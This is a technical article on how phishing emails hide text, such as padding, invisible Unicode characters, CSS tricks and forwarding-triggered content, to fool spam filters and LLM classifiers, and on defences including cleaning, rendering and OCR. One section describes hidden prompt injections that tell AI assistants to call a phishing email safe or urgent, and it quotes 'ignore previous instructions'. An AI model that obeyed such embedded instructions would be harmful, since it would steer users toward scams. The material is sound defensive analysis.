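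Hidden text can also mislead a filter before the email reaches the main classifier. Talos found an English phishing email that imitated Harbor Freight, an American tool retailer, and contained hidden French words. Microsoft's filtering service records each message's language in a header, and Talos concluded from that header that the French words had caused the service to misidentify the email's language. This mistake matters if a filter uses separate rules or models for each language, because rules for French may not recognise an English scam. Talos did not report that the mistake had caused the filter to accept the email.

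### Padding and hidden instructions

An attacker can also hide an instruction addressed to a language model, such as an order to describe the email as safe. Security writers often call this prompt injection. Bertiger and Wescott use the broader term "indirect prompt injection" for padding as well, but the two work differently. Padding gives the model misleading evidence and relies on it judging the text as usual, whereas a hidden instruction is meant to divert the model from that task.

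The difference affects which defences work. Training a model to examine an email without following instructions in it may stop a hidden instruction, but not a hidden newsletter, which the model would still examine. A rule that searches for phrases like "ignore previous instructions" would miss the newsletter too. Removing hidden text before the model reads the message can stop both kinds of hidden text.

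Language models that detect phishing well can still follow hidden instructions. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 detected phishing emails with more than 90% accuracy, but that attackers could exploit such systems through prompt injection.

Attackers use hidden instructions in real phishing emails, though not always against the filter. In *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, Mascellino (2026) described a campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed. Each email had a password-protected attachment to deceive the recipient and hidden instructions for any AI assistant that summarised the inbox. The assistant might then describe the email as urgent or legitimate and persuade a recipient who had overlooked it to open it. Barracuda did not say how common the campaign was. Bertiger and Wescott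 of Sublime Security reported that explicit commands to override a model's instructions made up less than 1% of the prompt injection they saw, and that padding was the most common kind.

### Padding in phishing emails from 2026

Bertiger and Wescott described two padded emails in detail. One, a fake cloud storage warning, contained text from a real Adidas newsletter in a font size of zero. They believe the attacker copied a newsletter that filters had already accepted, hoping the phishing email would resemble it. Public archives of marketing emails make such text easy to find. The other was the email with pale blue text on a pale blue background, which imitated a message about health insurance. Its hidden text was a scene from an online romance novel in which colleagues discuss how to improve a guide.

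Sublime's system caught both. In the first case, it relied on signs such as brand impersonation, urgent language, suspicious links and a sender who had never written to the recipient. The hidden newsletter changed none of these. In the second, Sublime's AI analyst identified the irrelevant story as an attempt to evade filters, which counted against the message.

Wescott told IT Brew, a technology news site, that he had seen "a few dozen" distinct cases in a single week. He also said of the method, "We did not see it work". This is limited evidence that the method fails, because Wescott would not have known about a padded email that got past Sublime's system unless someone had reported it.

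In July 2026, Barracuda reported that it had detected more than a million phishing emails padded with hidden text since April, in a campaign that offered rewards and gift cards from well-known shops. The hidden text consisted of stories, conversations and project notes, with many words like "puppy", "training" and "notes". In Barracuda's example, a 20-word lure sits inside a 400-word hidden story, so hidden text would make up about 95% of the message, more than in the hardest test by Shang and colleagues. Barracuda adds that attackers can use AI to write a different story for every email, which would weaken the retraining defence that worked for Lowd and Meek.

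To calculate an evasion rate, Barracuda would need to know how many padded emails its system missed, in addition to the million it detected. If it missed 1,000, the rate would be about 0.1%, and if it missed a million, the rate would be 50%. The detections show that attackers consider padding worth using on a large scale, but they may be wrong about how well it works.

### Hidden text and SpamAssassin scores

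Dalmiere and colleagues ran their 386 real phishing emails, which used different methods of evasion, through the SpamAssassin 4.0.1 filter with rules from 2025. They then used linear regression to estimate how much each method was associated with a higher or lower score when the other methods stayed the same.

The researchers coded each method as +1 if it was present and −1 if it was absent, so the difference in score between present and absent is twice the published coefficient. The table gives both the coefficient and this difference, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is also doubled.

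| Method | Emails | Coefficient | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in an image | 181 (47%) | −0.29 | −0.58 | −1.24 to 0.02 |
| Base64 encoding | 120 (31%) | −0.97 | −1.94 | −2.58 to −1.34 |
| Invalid HTML | 111 (29%) | +1.11 | +2.22 | 1.30 to 3.08 |
| Different plain-text part | 81 (21%) | −0.15 | −0.30 | −0.98 to 0.42 |
| Meaningful hidden text | 59 (15%) | +0.85 | +1.70 | −2.58 to 9.36 |
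| Long hidden random strings | 58 (15%) | +0.94 | +1.88 | −5.70 to 6.58 |
| Capitalised HTML tags | 20 (5%) | +0.01 | +0.02 | −1.68 to 1.56 |
| Words split with HTML tags | 16 (4%) | +0.08 | +0.16 | −1.36 to 1.66 |
| Look-alike letters | 1 (0.3%) | −0.91 | −1.82 | −5.88 to −1.24 |
| Phishing content in an attachment | 1 (0.3%) | +0.04 | +0.08 | −4.94 to 0.66 |

Dalmiere and colleagues found statistically significant associations between three methods and the filter's scores. Emails with Base64 encoding or text in images tended to score lower, although the result for images was borderline, and emails with invalid HTML tended to score higher. The last two rows are based on one email each, which is too few to support a conclusion.

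Neither kind of hidden text had a statistically significant effect. Both estimates are positive, which would mean that hidden text made messages look more suspicious to SpamAssassin. This is plausible because the filter has rules that add points for hidden text. But the intervals are very wide. For meaningful hidden text, the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of more than 2 points to an increase of more than 9. The study doesn't show whether hidden text helped the attackers, hurt them or made no difference. Attackers also tended to use the two kinds together, which makes their separate effects harder to estimate.

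Another reason not to conclude that padding is harmless is that the word-statistics component, its main target, may not have been trained. Dalmiere and colleagues installed SpamAssassin afresh and updated its rules, but they do not mention training this component. Without training, it would have had no word probabilities for the padding to influence, and the scores would have come from the other rules.

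Many of the emails may not have needed hidden text to get past the filter. According to the regression, a phishing email with none of the ten methods would score about 3.5 points, below the default threshold of 5.0. Shang and colleagues also found that SpamAssassin caught only 8.7% of the malicious mail in their collection, without any padding. Running the same emails through a trained filter with and without their hidden text would show its effect much more clearly than comparing different emails.

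## Removing hidden text before classification

A filter that removes hidden text gives its classifier a cleaned copy of the message. The recipient still gets the original, so a cleaning mistake can cause a misclassification without altering the delivered message. Cisco Talos recommends either stripping hidden text when a message arrives, before other detection software processes it, or using a separate filter at the mail gateway to ignore text hidden by styling.

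### The order of the steps

Cleaning takes seven steps:

1. Decode the message, undoing Base64 and similar encodings, and separate the plain-text version from the HTML version.
2. Parse the HTML into a tree of elements.
3. Resolve the CSS, working out the final style of every element.
4. Drop the text that a mail program would not display.
5. Strip invisible characters.
6. Rejoin the pieces of split words.
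7. Split the result into tokens.

Stripping invisible characters before parsing the HTML can leave some of them in the text. HTML lets a sender write any character as a numeric code, so a zero-width space may arrive as the seven ordinary characters `&#8203;`. The cleaner doesn't remove these, and the parser then turns them into a zero-width space. Stripping too early can also create new markup. A mail program doesn't recognise a tag whose name contains an invisible character, but a filter that removes the character before parsing will.

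A filter has to apply the CSS before it removes the tags, because the styles that hide text are set in the tags or applied to them. If it removes the tags first, it can no longer tell that the "orn" in "accornount" was hidden. If it replaces each tag with a space and later manages to drop "orn", it is left with "acc ount" rather than "account".

Whether the cleaner should join the remaining pieces of a word depends on how the sender hid the letters between them. With `display:none`, "acc" and "ount" touch on the screen, so the cleaner should join them, but with `visibility:hidden` the recipient sees a gap in the word. Apache SpamAssassin handles the invented email correctly. Its HTML-parsing code stores the sentence in three pieces, marks "orn" as invisible and can return the other two as "Your account is locked."

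In Apache SpamAssassin's *Bayes can be circumvented by faking invisible or near-invisible text* (2004), a discussion on the filter's bug tracker, one contributor noted that spammers commonly put padding in an email's plain-text version. A filter that cleans the HTML and then adds the plain text to it brings the padding back. Classifying the two versions separately avoids this and still protects the few people who read the plain text.

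### What normalisation leaves in place

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, defines four normalisation forms. NFC and NFD each use a single encoding for characters that have two equivalent ones, such as "é", which can be one character or an "e" followed by an accent. NFKC and NFKD also replace variants, such as full-width letters, with ordinary characters. None of the four removes the common invisible characters.

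| Character | Legitimate use | NFC and NFD | NFKC and NFKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space | Allows a line break, for example between Khmer words | Keep it | Keep it |
| Zero-width joiner and non-joiner | Control how neighbouring characters connect | Keep them | Keep them |
| Soft hyphen | Shows where a long word may break | Keep it | Keep it |
| Tag characters | Encode some flag emoji | Keep them | Keep them |
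| No-break space | Keeps two words on one line | Keep it | Make it an ordinary space |
| Full-width "a" | East Asian typography | Keep it | Make it an ordinary "a" |
| Cyrillic "а" | Russian and other languages | Keep it | Keep it |

A developer who runs every message through NFKC might believe the text is clean when invisible characters still split some of its words. A related Unicode operation, NFKC_Casefold, deletes the invisible characters in the table and also converts the text to lower case. The simplest alternative is to strip a list of invisible characters and then apply NFKC. Stripping should come first because an invisible character between an "e" and its accent prevents normalisation from combining them.

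Look-alike letters aren't hidden text, but they defeat word matching in the same way. The Cyrillic "а" is a different letter from the Latin "a", and a filter can't convert every Cyrillic letter without garbling Russian mail. Unicode publishes a table of confusable characters that software can use to reduce each word to a "skeleton" and compare the results. The table is only for comparison because it makes changes such as turning "m" into "rn", and a classifier trained on ordinary words couldn't use the converted text.

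SpamAssassin's method is more manual. According to its documentation, rule authors can use a placeholder that matches many variants of one letter, but body rules work on raw bytes and can't use Unicode character classes. An author who wants to match "any invisible character" therefore has to list the byte sequences.

### "Funding" and the Welsh flag

In 2026, Microsoft described a large phishing campaign that offered business loans and split financial words with tag characters. The Unicode tag block runs from U+E0000 to U+E007F and contains an invisible copy of each printable ASCII character (the basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation). The attacker put the copy of the space, U+E0020, between "fun" and "ding", so the recipient saw "funding".

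| What the filter does | What it gets |
|---|---|
| Searches for the literal word "funding" | No match |
| Applies NFKC | "fun", the tag character and "ding" |
| Splits the text into a language model's tokens | Possibly "fun", an unfamiliar token and "ding" |
| Translates tag characters into their visible equivalents | "fun ding" |
| Strips tag characters | "funding" |

Translating invisible characters into visible ones is a reasonable way to reveal an instruction hidden for an AI model. It doesn't repair a word split by an invisible space, because the translation turns that space into a real one. A filter that checks for both attacks therefore needs two copies of the text, one with the invisible characters translated and one with them removed. Microsoft advises stripping or converting invisible characters before any keyword or signature check, and before an AI assistant reads the message.

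SpamAssassin's word-statistics component may recover the word by accident. If a body token contains anything other than ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols, the code adds a second copy without the extra characters. The developers wanted "Foo!" to count as "Foo" as well, but this should also turn the split word into "funding". It doesn't work for long tokens, which the code handles differently, and it doesn't help hand-written rules.

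A rule that applies to every tag character also affects the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain them. The Welsh flag is a black flag followed by tag characters that spell "gbwls" and one that marks the end. Microsoft's first detection signature matched any tag character, so it matched legitimate messages that contained one of these flags. After Microsoft excluded the flags, most of the remaining matches came from email-security gateways, mailbox providers and researchers testing the characters. The exception should cover only the complete flag sequence, because if a flag exempted the whole message, an attacker could evade the rule by adding one to every email.

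The zero-width joiner and non-joiner have many more legitimate uses. Persian uses the non-joiner to keep a prefix or ending visibly separate from the rest of a word without adding a space. In several Indian scripts, the two characters control whether neighbouring consonants merge into a combined shape. The joiner also combines emoji, so a woman, a joiner and a laptop display as a single picture of a woman at a computer.

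Removing all invisible characters from the filter's copy of a message does little damage. The flags of England, Scotland and Wales become identical black flags, the emoji of a woman at a laptop splits into a woman and a laptop, and some Persian words lose a distinction in spelling. A classifier trained on text cleaned in the same way would be barely affected, although a filter with many Persian or Hindi users might prefer to keep joiners between letters of those scripts. Treating every invisible character as a sign of phishing would do far more harm, because it would penalise Persian speakers, emoji users, and newsletters that put invisible characters after the preview text. A joiner between two Latin letters within a brand name is much better evidence of phishing.

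A filter can remove the characters and still record that they were there. Rspamd's release notes for version 1.9.0 list a change to "ignore and mark invisible spaces" and separate detection of zero-width spaces in links. ActiveCampaign, the email-marketing service the loan campaign used to send its mail, told Microsoft that its moderation system gives messages with invisible characters the same verdict as messages without them. It also treats heavy use of such characters as suspicious.

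### Working out which styles apply

Invisible characters are easy to find because each has its own Unicode code point. Text hidden with CSS is harder to find because the style that hides it may be inherited from an element many levels above it. Suppose a phishing email uses the arrangement Betts and colleagues described, in which an outer container makes its text white and an inner element makes its own text black. The container holds part of a friendly note, then the inner element with the phishing text, then more of the note.

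SpamAssassin's HTML parser keeps a stack of styles to track such changes. At each opening tag that can affect text, it copies the current style, applies the new tag's settings and puts the result on top of the stack. At the closing tag, it discards that style and returns to the one underneath.

| Position in the email | Text colour | Background | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the container | Black | White | Visible |
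| Friendly note | White | White | Hidden |
| Phishing text in the inner element | Black | White | Visible |
| Rest of the note | White | White | Hidden |

A filter that only searches for white text would find the container's setting, but deleting the whole container would remove the phishing text and leave the classifier with nothing suspicious to examine. If the filter checked only the tag nearest each word, it could miss the friendly note.

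Inheritance also differs between properties. An inner element can make its text visible again if the outer element used a white font or `visibility:hidden`, but not if the outer element used `display:none`, which removes everything inside it, whatever the inner elements specify. A cleaner that treats all these properties the same way will sometimes mistake hidden text for visible text.

Searching for single CSS properties also flags legitimate mail, such as an email with white text on a dark button or a newsletter with separate layouts for phones and computers. To resolve the newsletter's CSS, the cleaner has to assume a screen width, so it may drop text that is visible on a phone.

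Style blocks cause another problem, because a sender can define a style once at the start of the HTML and apply it to many elements later. In the fake Outlook password notice that Cisco Talos tested on GPT-4o mini, a rule at the top set the font size to zero, and the attacker applied it to random characters inside phrases such as "Password Expiry Notice". The code in Apache's repository would treat those characters as visible, because it skips style blocks and doesn't use CSS font sizes to decide what is hidden.

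Rspamd (2021) announced that version 3.0 built a full tree of HTML elements and had its own CSS parser, partly to separate visible from invisible content. The new parser could read emails that the old one had completely ruined. At its release, it supported only simple selectors (a selector is the part of a CSS rule that determines which elements the rule affects), so a rule with a more complicated selector might still have hidden text from the recipient while the filter treated it as visible.

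Once a filter knows the colours, it still has to decide whether they are too similar. A 2021 version of the visibility code, in Rspamd's *Html/Css*, calculates a distance from the differences in red, green and blue and the average red value $\bar R$ of the two colours:

$$d = \frac{1}{256}\sqrt{2\Delta_R^2 + 4\Delta_G^2 + 3\Delta_B^2 + \frac{\bar R\,(\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_B^2)}{256}}$$

This version of Rspamd treats text as invisible if $d$ is below 0.1. For the pale blue text that Sublime Security found, the differences are 5, 3 and 2 and the average red value is 227.5, so $d$ is about 0.04 and the text counts as hidden. SpamAssassin also counts it as hidden. On a white background, SpamAssassin counts grey text as hidden if it is up to 16 steps darker on the 255-step scale, while the limit in this version of Rspamd is 8.

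### Discarding hidden text or keeping it as evidence

Once a filter has separated hidden text from visible text, it can discard the hidden text or use it as evidence. SpamAssassin's developers and users argued about which to do in 2004, and most of their arguments still apply.

Discarding hidden text is simple and prevents hidden padding from influencing the classifier. It also saves database lookups, since the filter has to look up each token. One participant worried about an attack with 20,000 random hidden words, which would add only about 100 kilobytes to a message. His own mail averaged 262 tokens per message. The current code stops collecting hidden words once it has 50,000 tokens, which limits such attacks but wouldn't have stopped the one he described.

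The main argument against discarding hidden text is that the cleaner makes mistakes. If a filter ignores everything it classifies as hidden, an attacker can try to get phishing text classified that way while keeping it visible to the recipient. One contributor attached a message that SpamAssassin treated as invisible even though Firefox displayed it. He argued that such tricks would always be possible unless the filter included something close to a full rendering system. The code has also misjudged legitimate mail. It treats text as hidden if it can't parse the colour, and comments in the file describe fixes for valid CSS values, such as "inherit", that it had treated as invalid colours.

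Hidden padding can also help the filter detect spam. In the 2005 discussion of whether to ignore invisible text, a SpamAssassin contributor wrote that padding had generally proved a very good indicator of spam. Legitimate senders rarely hide lists of random dictionary words, so a filter trained on a few such lists can recognise others.

A developer tested three options on a large collection of sorted mail, using the same classifier thresholds and costs as the test described earlier.

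| Treatment of hidden words | Missed spam | Unsure spam | False positives | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 270 | 3,872 | 2 | $704.50 |
| Learn them separately, with a prefix | 270 | 3,861 | 2 | $703.50 |
| Mix them with visible words | 261 | 3,840 | 2 | $693.40 |

Mixing hidden and visible text worked slightly better than removing the hidden text, which surprised the developer. He suggested that much recent spam left its padding visible, so words learned from hidden padding might have helped the filter recognise visible padding. The differences are very small, though. If he used the same 23,337 spam messages as before, missing nine fewer is an improvement of 0.04 percentage points.

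An earlier run had seemed to favour discarding hidden text. In Apache SpamAssassin's *Bayes tweaks to test*, the same developer reported that the classifier missed 243 spam messages, a 7% reduction, when it used only visible text. He later found that part of the improvement came from a bug in how the code divided words into tokens.

He preferred to learn hidden words separately, mainly because he expected attackers to exploit a filter that discarded them. The code still contains this method, which marks hidden words with the prefix "I*:". One critic feared this would cause false positives. If the filter had seen a neutral word hidden only in spam, that word would count against a legitimate newsletter that hid it. In a single day's HTML mail, SpamAssassin's rule for invisible fonts had matched 10.7% of spam and 2.4% of legitimate messages. The critic withdrew the objection after the test showed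 no increase in false positives, but the test had only two false positives, too few to detect a small effect.

Another contributor pointed out that the best treatment depends on the length of the hidden text. Removing hidden letters from inside a word makes it recognisable again, but long hidden passages are worth keeping because they help to identify spam. He suggested removing any hidden run of fewer than about six characters. A modern filter could do this and keep the longer passages separate from the visible text, so that they don't count as part of the message.

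Rspamd keeps hidden text too. Stakhov (2021), in *Allow to get invisible content from html*, added a function that lets the filter's rules read it separately. The rules in Rspamd's *html.lua* turn several kinds of hiding into points:

| Sign | Points |
|---|---|
| Hidden elements | 0.05 for one, rising to 1 for ten or more |
| Elements with a font size of zero | 0.1 for one, rising to 1 for more than ten |
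| Low-contrast text | None up to 10% of the text, 1.6 at 20%, 4 at 50% or more |

This scale suits legitimate mail, because a newsletter with one hidden preview sentence gets 0.05 points, which will hardly ever change the verdict. But the rule counts hidden elements rather than words, so a single hidden paragraph of 400 words also gets 0.05. This weakness matters less if the classifier reads only the visible text, because the hidden paragraph then can't lower the score.

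If the classifier is a large language model, the filter shouldn't show it the hidden text, which may contain instructions. The filter can preserve the evidence by giving the model the visible text and a short note that the message also contains, for example, 400 words in a font size of zero.

### Training a model to tolerate altered characters

Cleaning depends on a list of known tricks. Google's *Improving text classification* (2023) describes a different approach called RETVec, the Resilient and Efficient Text Vectorizer. A vectorizer converts text into lists of numbers that a neural network can process. Many vectorizers look up each word or fragment in a fixed vocabulary, so altering a word may completely change its numbers. RETVec calculates the numbers from the word's characters, and Google trained it to give similar numbers to a word and its misspellings. Inserting or substituting a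 character should therefore change the numbers only slightly, even if no one anticipated that particular change.

Google replaced the vectorizer in Gmail's spam classifier with RETVec. According to The Hacker News' *Defense Against Spam and Malicious Emails* (2023), this improved the spam detection rate by 38% over the baseline and reduced the false positive rate by 19.4%. Improving both is impressive because catching more spam usually means flagging more legitimate email.

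The 38% figure is hard to interpret without the original detection rate. If it means the classifier caught 38% more spam than before, the old one caught at most about 72%, since 72% times 1.38 is almost 100%. That would be a low rate for Gmail as a whole, so the figure may describe one component or a difficult selection of mail. It also combines every effect of the new vectorizer, including better handling of ordinary typing errors, so the effect on invisible characters can't be separated out.

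After RETVec, invisible characters could still mislead some other models in the tests on text messages from 2025 and 2026. In its report on the loan campaign, Microsoft recommended stripping such characters before analysis. It also warned that a filter may handle the familiar zero-width space correctly but not the rarer tag characters.

A model that tolerates altered characters may still recognise a word when a cleaner misses a character that its developers forgot. But if the model treats the altered word and the original as almost the same, it can't easily use the alteration as evidence. Tolerance also doesn't help against padding. The hidden note about choir practice contains only correctly spelled words, so RETVec would convert it accurately and the classifier would count it in the email's favour. A filter can combine cleaning with a tolerant model, and Gmail's may well do so, even though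 RETVec can work without cleaning.

### What cleaning cannot remove

Even a cleaner that removes all hidden text leaves visible padding, such as the gardening text below the blank space in the earlier example. Removing this padding would delete part of the displayed message. Pale grey text just above a filter's colour limit also remains after cleaning.

A filter could give less weight to text far down the page, but long newsletters and email threads have important content there. Retraining on padded mail may help more, although its results have varied widely between studies.

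Cleaning doesn't help against the rewritten phishing emails that Liu and Stirewalt tested either, or against messages sent as pictures of text.

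## Rendering the message and classifying what the recipient sees

To remove hidden text, a cleaner has to work out from the HTML and CSS what a mail program would display. A filter can instead render the message in a browser and classify the resulting image. In an early presentation on spammers' tricks, Graham-Cumming (2003) showed an HTML comment splitting the word "millionaire" and concluded that mail parsers would probably need some kind of rendering engine.

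### From source to picture to verdict

The filter first loads the message's HTML in a headless browser, which runs on a server without opening a window. The message may be an attack on the browser, so the operator has to isolate the browser, typically by switching off JavaScript (which mail programs don't normally run either), blocking access to internal networks and opening each message in a fresh copy.

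The browser applies the CSS and draws the page. The filter saves a screenshot of the whole page, including anything a recipient would have to scroll down to see. Betts and colleagues did this with Chromium, the open-source browser that Google Chrome is based on. They adjusted it to ignore features that many mail programs don't support, such as CSS animation.

An OCR program then finds the areas of the screenshot that look like text and converts them to characters. The program Betts and colleagues used also reports the position of each text block on the page. The filter can give the text to any text classifier and the screenshot to an image classifier, which can use logos, colours and layout.

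In the invented bank's phishing email, the screenshot shows "Your account is locked." The classifier therefore never receives "accornount" or the friendly note about choir practice. The filter needs no rule about `display:none`, because the browser has already applied it. Invisible characters don't appear in the screenshot either. Microsoft noted that filters without this kind of OCR may miss words split with tag characters.

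Rendering also works on hiding methods that no one has analysed, because a browser only has to draw the page, whereas a cleaner would need code for each method. Betts and colleagues found 63 emails that hid text by manipulating tables, for instance by resizing a whole row or column, and 14 that either used a unique method or had HTML too badly structured for them to identify one.

In *Classifying spam emails using agglomerative hierarchical clustering and a topic-based approach* (2024), Jáñez-Martino, Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues applied the method to about 29,500 spam emails in English and Spanish. They treated every spam email with an HTML part as suspect, without first checking for hidden text. They converted each HTML body into a greyscale image and extracted the text with Tesseract, an open-source OCR program. Their best classifiers chose the right topic out of eleven for 94.6% of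 the English emails and 98.5% of the Spanish ones. These figures don't show how well rendering detects spam, because the collection contained no legitimate mail and the researchers did not compare results with and without OCR.

### Reading the drawing commands

A filter can also read the instructions for drawing a message instead of analysing the resulting picture. To display a page, a browser sends commands to its graphics software, such as to draw particular letters at a given position in a given font and colour. According to Betts and colleagues, Moens and colleagues (2010) used the rendering engine in this way to detect hidden text and reconstruct the visible text without OCR, which required a lot of computation at the time. *Method for detecting and resolving hidden text salting* (2009), a patent application with almost the same title as their paper, describes what appears to be the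 same method in detail.

The software intercepts every command that draws text and lists the letters with their sizes, colours and positions. It also records shapes that might cover them. A letter counts as visible only if it passes five tests:

- Its font size is large enough.
- Its outline is large enough.
- Its colour contrasts with the background.
- No other shape covers most of it.
- Most of it lies inside the area that the program displays.

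The software can sample the background at the centre of each letter. This should avoid SpamAssassin's mistake with white text in a black box, because the sample would be black. It should also identify red text on top of a separate red element.

The software must then put the visible letters in order. An attacker can write a message column by column in the source, so that the letters make sense only when the recipient reads across the rendered page. The software divides the page into blocks and tries several reading directions for each. It scores each direction on the alignment of the letters, the lengths of the resulting words, the sequences of letters and the share of words found in a dictionary.

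| | Drawing commands | Screenshot and OCR |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the letters | Exact | OCR can misread them |
| Words inside an image | Missed | Read |
| Faint or tiny text | Fixed limits decide | The OCR program's behaviour decides |
| Hidden text | Identified and available as evidence | Missing from the result |
| Software required | A modified rendering engine | Any browser |

In *VBSF*, Hossary and Tomasin (2025) preferred the screenshot because it does not depend on a particular rendering process. According to the patent application, its limits for visibility are somewhat arbitrary. Its basic tests also assume solid colours and opaque shapes, so transparent text requires tests that are more complex and take more computation. The application suggests combining the two methods by running OCR on the images in a message and adding the recognised letters to the list. This is probably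 the better design for a filter that already uses a modified rendering engine, since OCR errors would affect only the words inside images.

### The argument for rendering

The case for classifying a screenshot rests on three premises:

1. The filter's picture matches what the recipient sees.
2. OCR reads what a person would read in that picture.
3. The classifier judges visible text well.

If the first two are true, hidden text can't change the verdict, because none of it reaches the classifier. The verdict is reliable only if the third is also true. All three have exceptions.

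### Whether the filter's picture matches the recipient's

Mail programs differ, so the same message can have several correct renderings. Betts and colleagues tried to make Chromium behave like a typical mail program but concluded that no single configuration could be completely accurate. Fonts can cause differences too, because if the filter's server has no font for a script, the browser may draw empty boxes where the recipient sees words.

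A message's appearance also depends on the recipient's screen width and settings. In dark mode, some mail programs change a message's colours, and the sender can supply separate dark-mode colours for programs that support them. If a program darkens the background but leaves the text white, a hidden white paragraph becomes visible. An attacker could also make the phishing text readable only in a setting that the filter doesn't use.

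The filter can respond by rendering the message several times, for example at desktop and phone widths and in light and dark mode. It should classify each picture separately and act on the most suspicious verdict. If it pooled the text from all the pictures, padding visible in one could outweigh phishing text visible in another. Each extra picture adds computation and another chance of a false positive. If that chance is 0.1% per picture, four pictures would give a message at most a 0.4% chance of being wrongly flagged, and probably much less, because a classifier would tend to make the same mistake on similar pictures.

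Rendering messages with a few common settings should be enough for most mass phishing, since an attacker who writes to millions of people needs the message to be readable in most mail programs. A targeted attacker may know which program the victim uses, but in that case the defender often knows too. A company whose staff all use Outlook, for example, can render messages as Outlook does.

Even a correct scan can miss text that appears only after someone forwards the email. Lutra Security's *Kobold letters* demonstrated such an attack in 2024. Forwarding usually places the original message inside an additional HTML element, and CSS can make text appear only when that element is present. The method worked in Thunderbird and Outlook on the web. Gmail removes the styling from forwarded messages, so text that the CSS had hidden appears. The person who forwards the email sees nothing unusual, and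 the second recipient gets a phishing message from a colleague who will confirm sending it. Mozilla, which develops Thunderbird, postponed any countermeasures, Microsoft closed the report without immediate action, and Google said it was working on a fix.

To catch such a message, a filter has to render it again when it is forwarded, even by someone inside the company. The filter also has to imitate the mail program closely. In Thunderbird, the trick depends on an element that the program puts around a message when displaying it, so a browser that renders the message alone might leave the phishing text hidden.

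Remote images are a more common problem. They are stored on a web server instead of in the email, and the mail program downloads them when the recipient opens the message. The sender can therefore replace an image after the filter has scanned it, or send one image to the filter's network and another to everyone else. Betts and colleagues excluded 1,260,292 emails because of remote images, 38% of those with HTML to display. Their emails were up to two decades old, so many of the original images would have been unavailable anyway. A live filter can download the images on the day the message arrives.

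The best solution is for the provider to keep the image it scanned and show the recipient that copy, so the sender can't change it later. This works only if the recipient's mail program gets its images from the provider. If it doesn't, the filter can download the image again when the recipient opens the message, or the program can block remote images from unfamiliar senders. Downloading every image on arrival also helps against attackers who use tracking pixels to learn which test messages reached the inbox, because they would see a download for every message, whether or not the filter had accepted it.

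### Whether OCR reads what a person reads

OCR can err by reading text that a person wouldn't notice, which lets padding back in, or by missing text that a person reads easily.

Faint text, such as the pale blue text that Sublime Security found, can cause the first kind. A common formula for converting colours to grey is

$$Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B$$

The hidden text has a brightness of about 236 and the background about 240, on a scale from 0 to 255. A person sees an empty area, but the pixel values still contain the shapes of the letters. Many OCR programs then convert the image to black and white using a cut-off between light and dark. If the program uses one cut-off for the whole page, somewhere between the black phishing text and the pale background, the faint text turns white and disappears. If it chooses a separate cut-off for each area, it may set one at 238 and turn the hidden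 romance scene into crisp black letters.

Whether OCR can read tiny text depends on the scale of the screenshot. Cisco Talos had to enlarge the hidden order confirmation in the fake PayPal email from 1 pixel to 20 before it became visible in the corner of the message. At 1 pixel, letters have no recognisable shape, so OCR can't read them either. But a developer may render pages at a larger scale to help OCR read ordinary small print. At four times the normal scale, 3-pixel text is 12 pixels high, and the software may be able to read it even though the recipient can't.

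A developer can prevent both mistakes by rendering at normal scale and reducing the contrast slightly before OCR, so that barely visible differences vanish. The amount needs testing, because reducing the contrast too much would remove pale footers that people can read. The developer therefore still has to choose a numerical limit for visibility, but rendering ensures that the limit applies to the colours on the finished page.

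Failing to read visible text is the more serious mistake, since the classifier may then have no sign of phishing. Converting a picture to grey can cause this, because red letters and an equally bright green background become the same grey. Dalmiere and colleagues list poor image quality, complex backgrounds, unusual fonts and deliberate distortion as further causes. Even if OCR reads each letter correctly 99% of the time, it gets only about 92% of eight-letter words entirely right, assuming the errors are independent.

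Attackers began exploiting this weakness soon after filters started using OCR. Fumera, Pillai and Roli (2006), in *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images*, reported that spammers were not yet disguising the text in their images but predicted that they would. Less than a year later, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2007), in *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images*, based an experiment on disguises already found in real spam. They replaced the images attached to 1,779 spam emails with artificial ones, which they disguised to different degrees, and used an OCR plug-in for SpamAssassin to search them for suspicious words.

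| Disguise | Plug-in's detection rate, no disguise | Detection rate, strongest disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Random colours in the text and background | 100% | 0% |
| Uneven letters over coloured shapes | 100% | about 66% |
| Thin lines cutting through the letters | 100% | 0% |

People could still read all the images. SpamAssassin as a whole caught 75% to 90% of the emails even when the plug-in recognised none of the images, with its word-statistics component and internet checks switched on. On real image spam, the plug-in raised the filter's detection rate from 80.8% to 86.8%.

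This experiment is a poor guide to the accuracy of current OCR, which is much better than the program Biggio and colleagues tested. The plug-in also searched only for particular words, so it could fail even if OCR had read most of the message. Attackers also have better methods now. Betts and colleagues cite later research on adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to mislead a particular OCR program.

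Fumera and colleagues pointed out that disguised text is less useful for phishing, because a fake bank message has to look professional and uneven letters over coloured shapes would make many recipients suspicious. This argument is weaker against adversarial changes, which may be too small to notice. Biggio and colleagues recommended detecting the disguise itself, since legitimate senders have little reason to make text hard for software to read. A filter can also allow for small differences when it compares OCR's output with suspicious words, so that one wrong letter doesn't prevent a match.

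OCR errors on ordinary messages are easier to handle. A developer can train the classifier on OCR output, which contains the same kinds of errors as the text it will later classify. Fumera and colleagues suggested building the classifier's vocabulary only from text that had not gone through OCR, which keeps misread words out.

### Whether the classifier judges visible text well

Perfect rendering and OCR would still pass on visible padding, such as the gardening text that follows several blank screens.

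A screenshot makes this padding easier to handle because OCR can report the position of every word, which lets the filter classify the first screen separately from the rest of the page. In the earlier example, the phishing text contributed +6 and the 200 harmless words −10. If the harmless words were all below the first screen, that screen would still score +6. A long newsletter that opens with an urgent sales pitch might look more suspicious on its first screen than as a whole, so the first screen should not decide the verdict alone.

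Other phishing emails have very little text. A message may consist of a logo, the words "View document" and a button. OCR reads this correctly, but a text classifier has almost no text to analyze, and many legitimate notifications look the same.

An image classifier can use the logo and layout. *A Computer Vision Approach to Visual Fraud Detection in Phishing Websites* (2026) argues that this evidence stays useful longer than text or web addresses, because an attacker can change a domain or regenerate HTML in minutes but has to copy the brand's appearance faithfully to deceive anyone. The paper is about websites, but its argument also applies to emails that imitate a brand.

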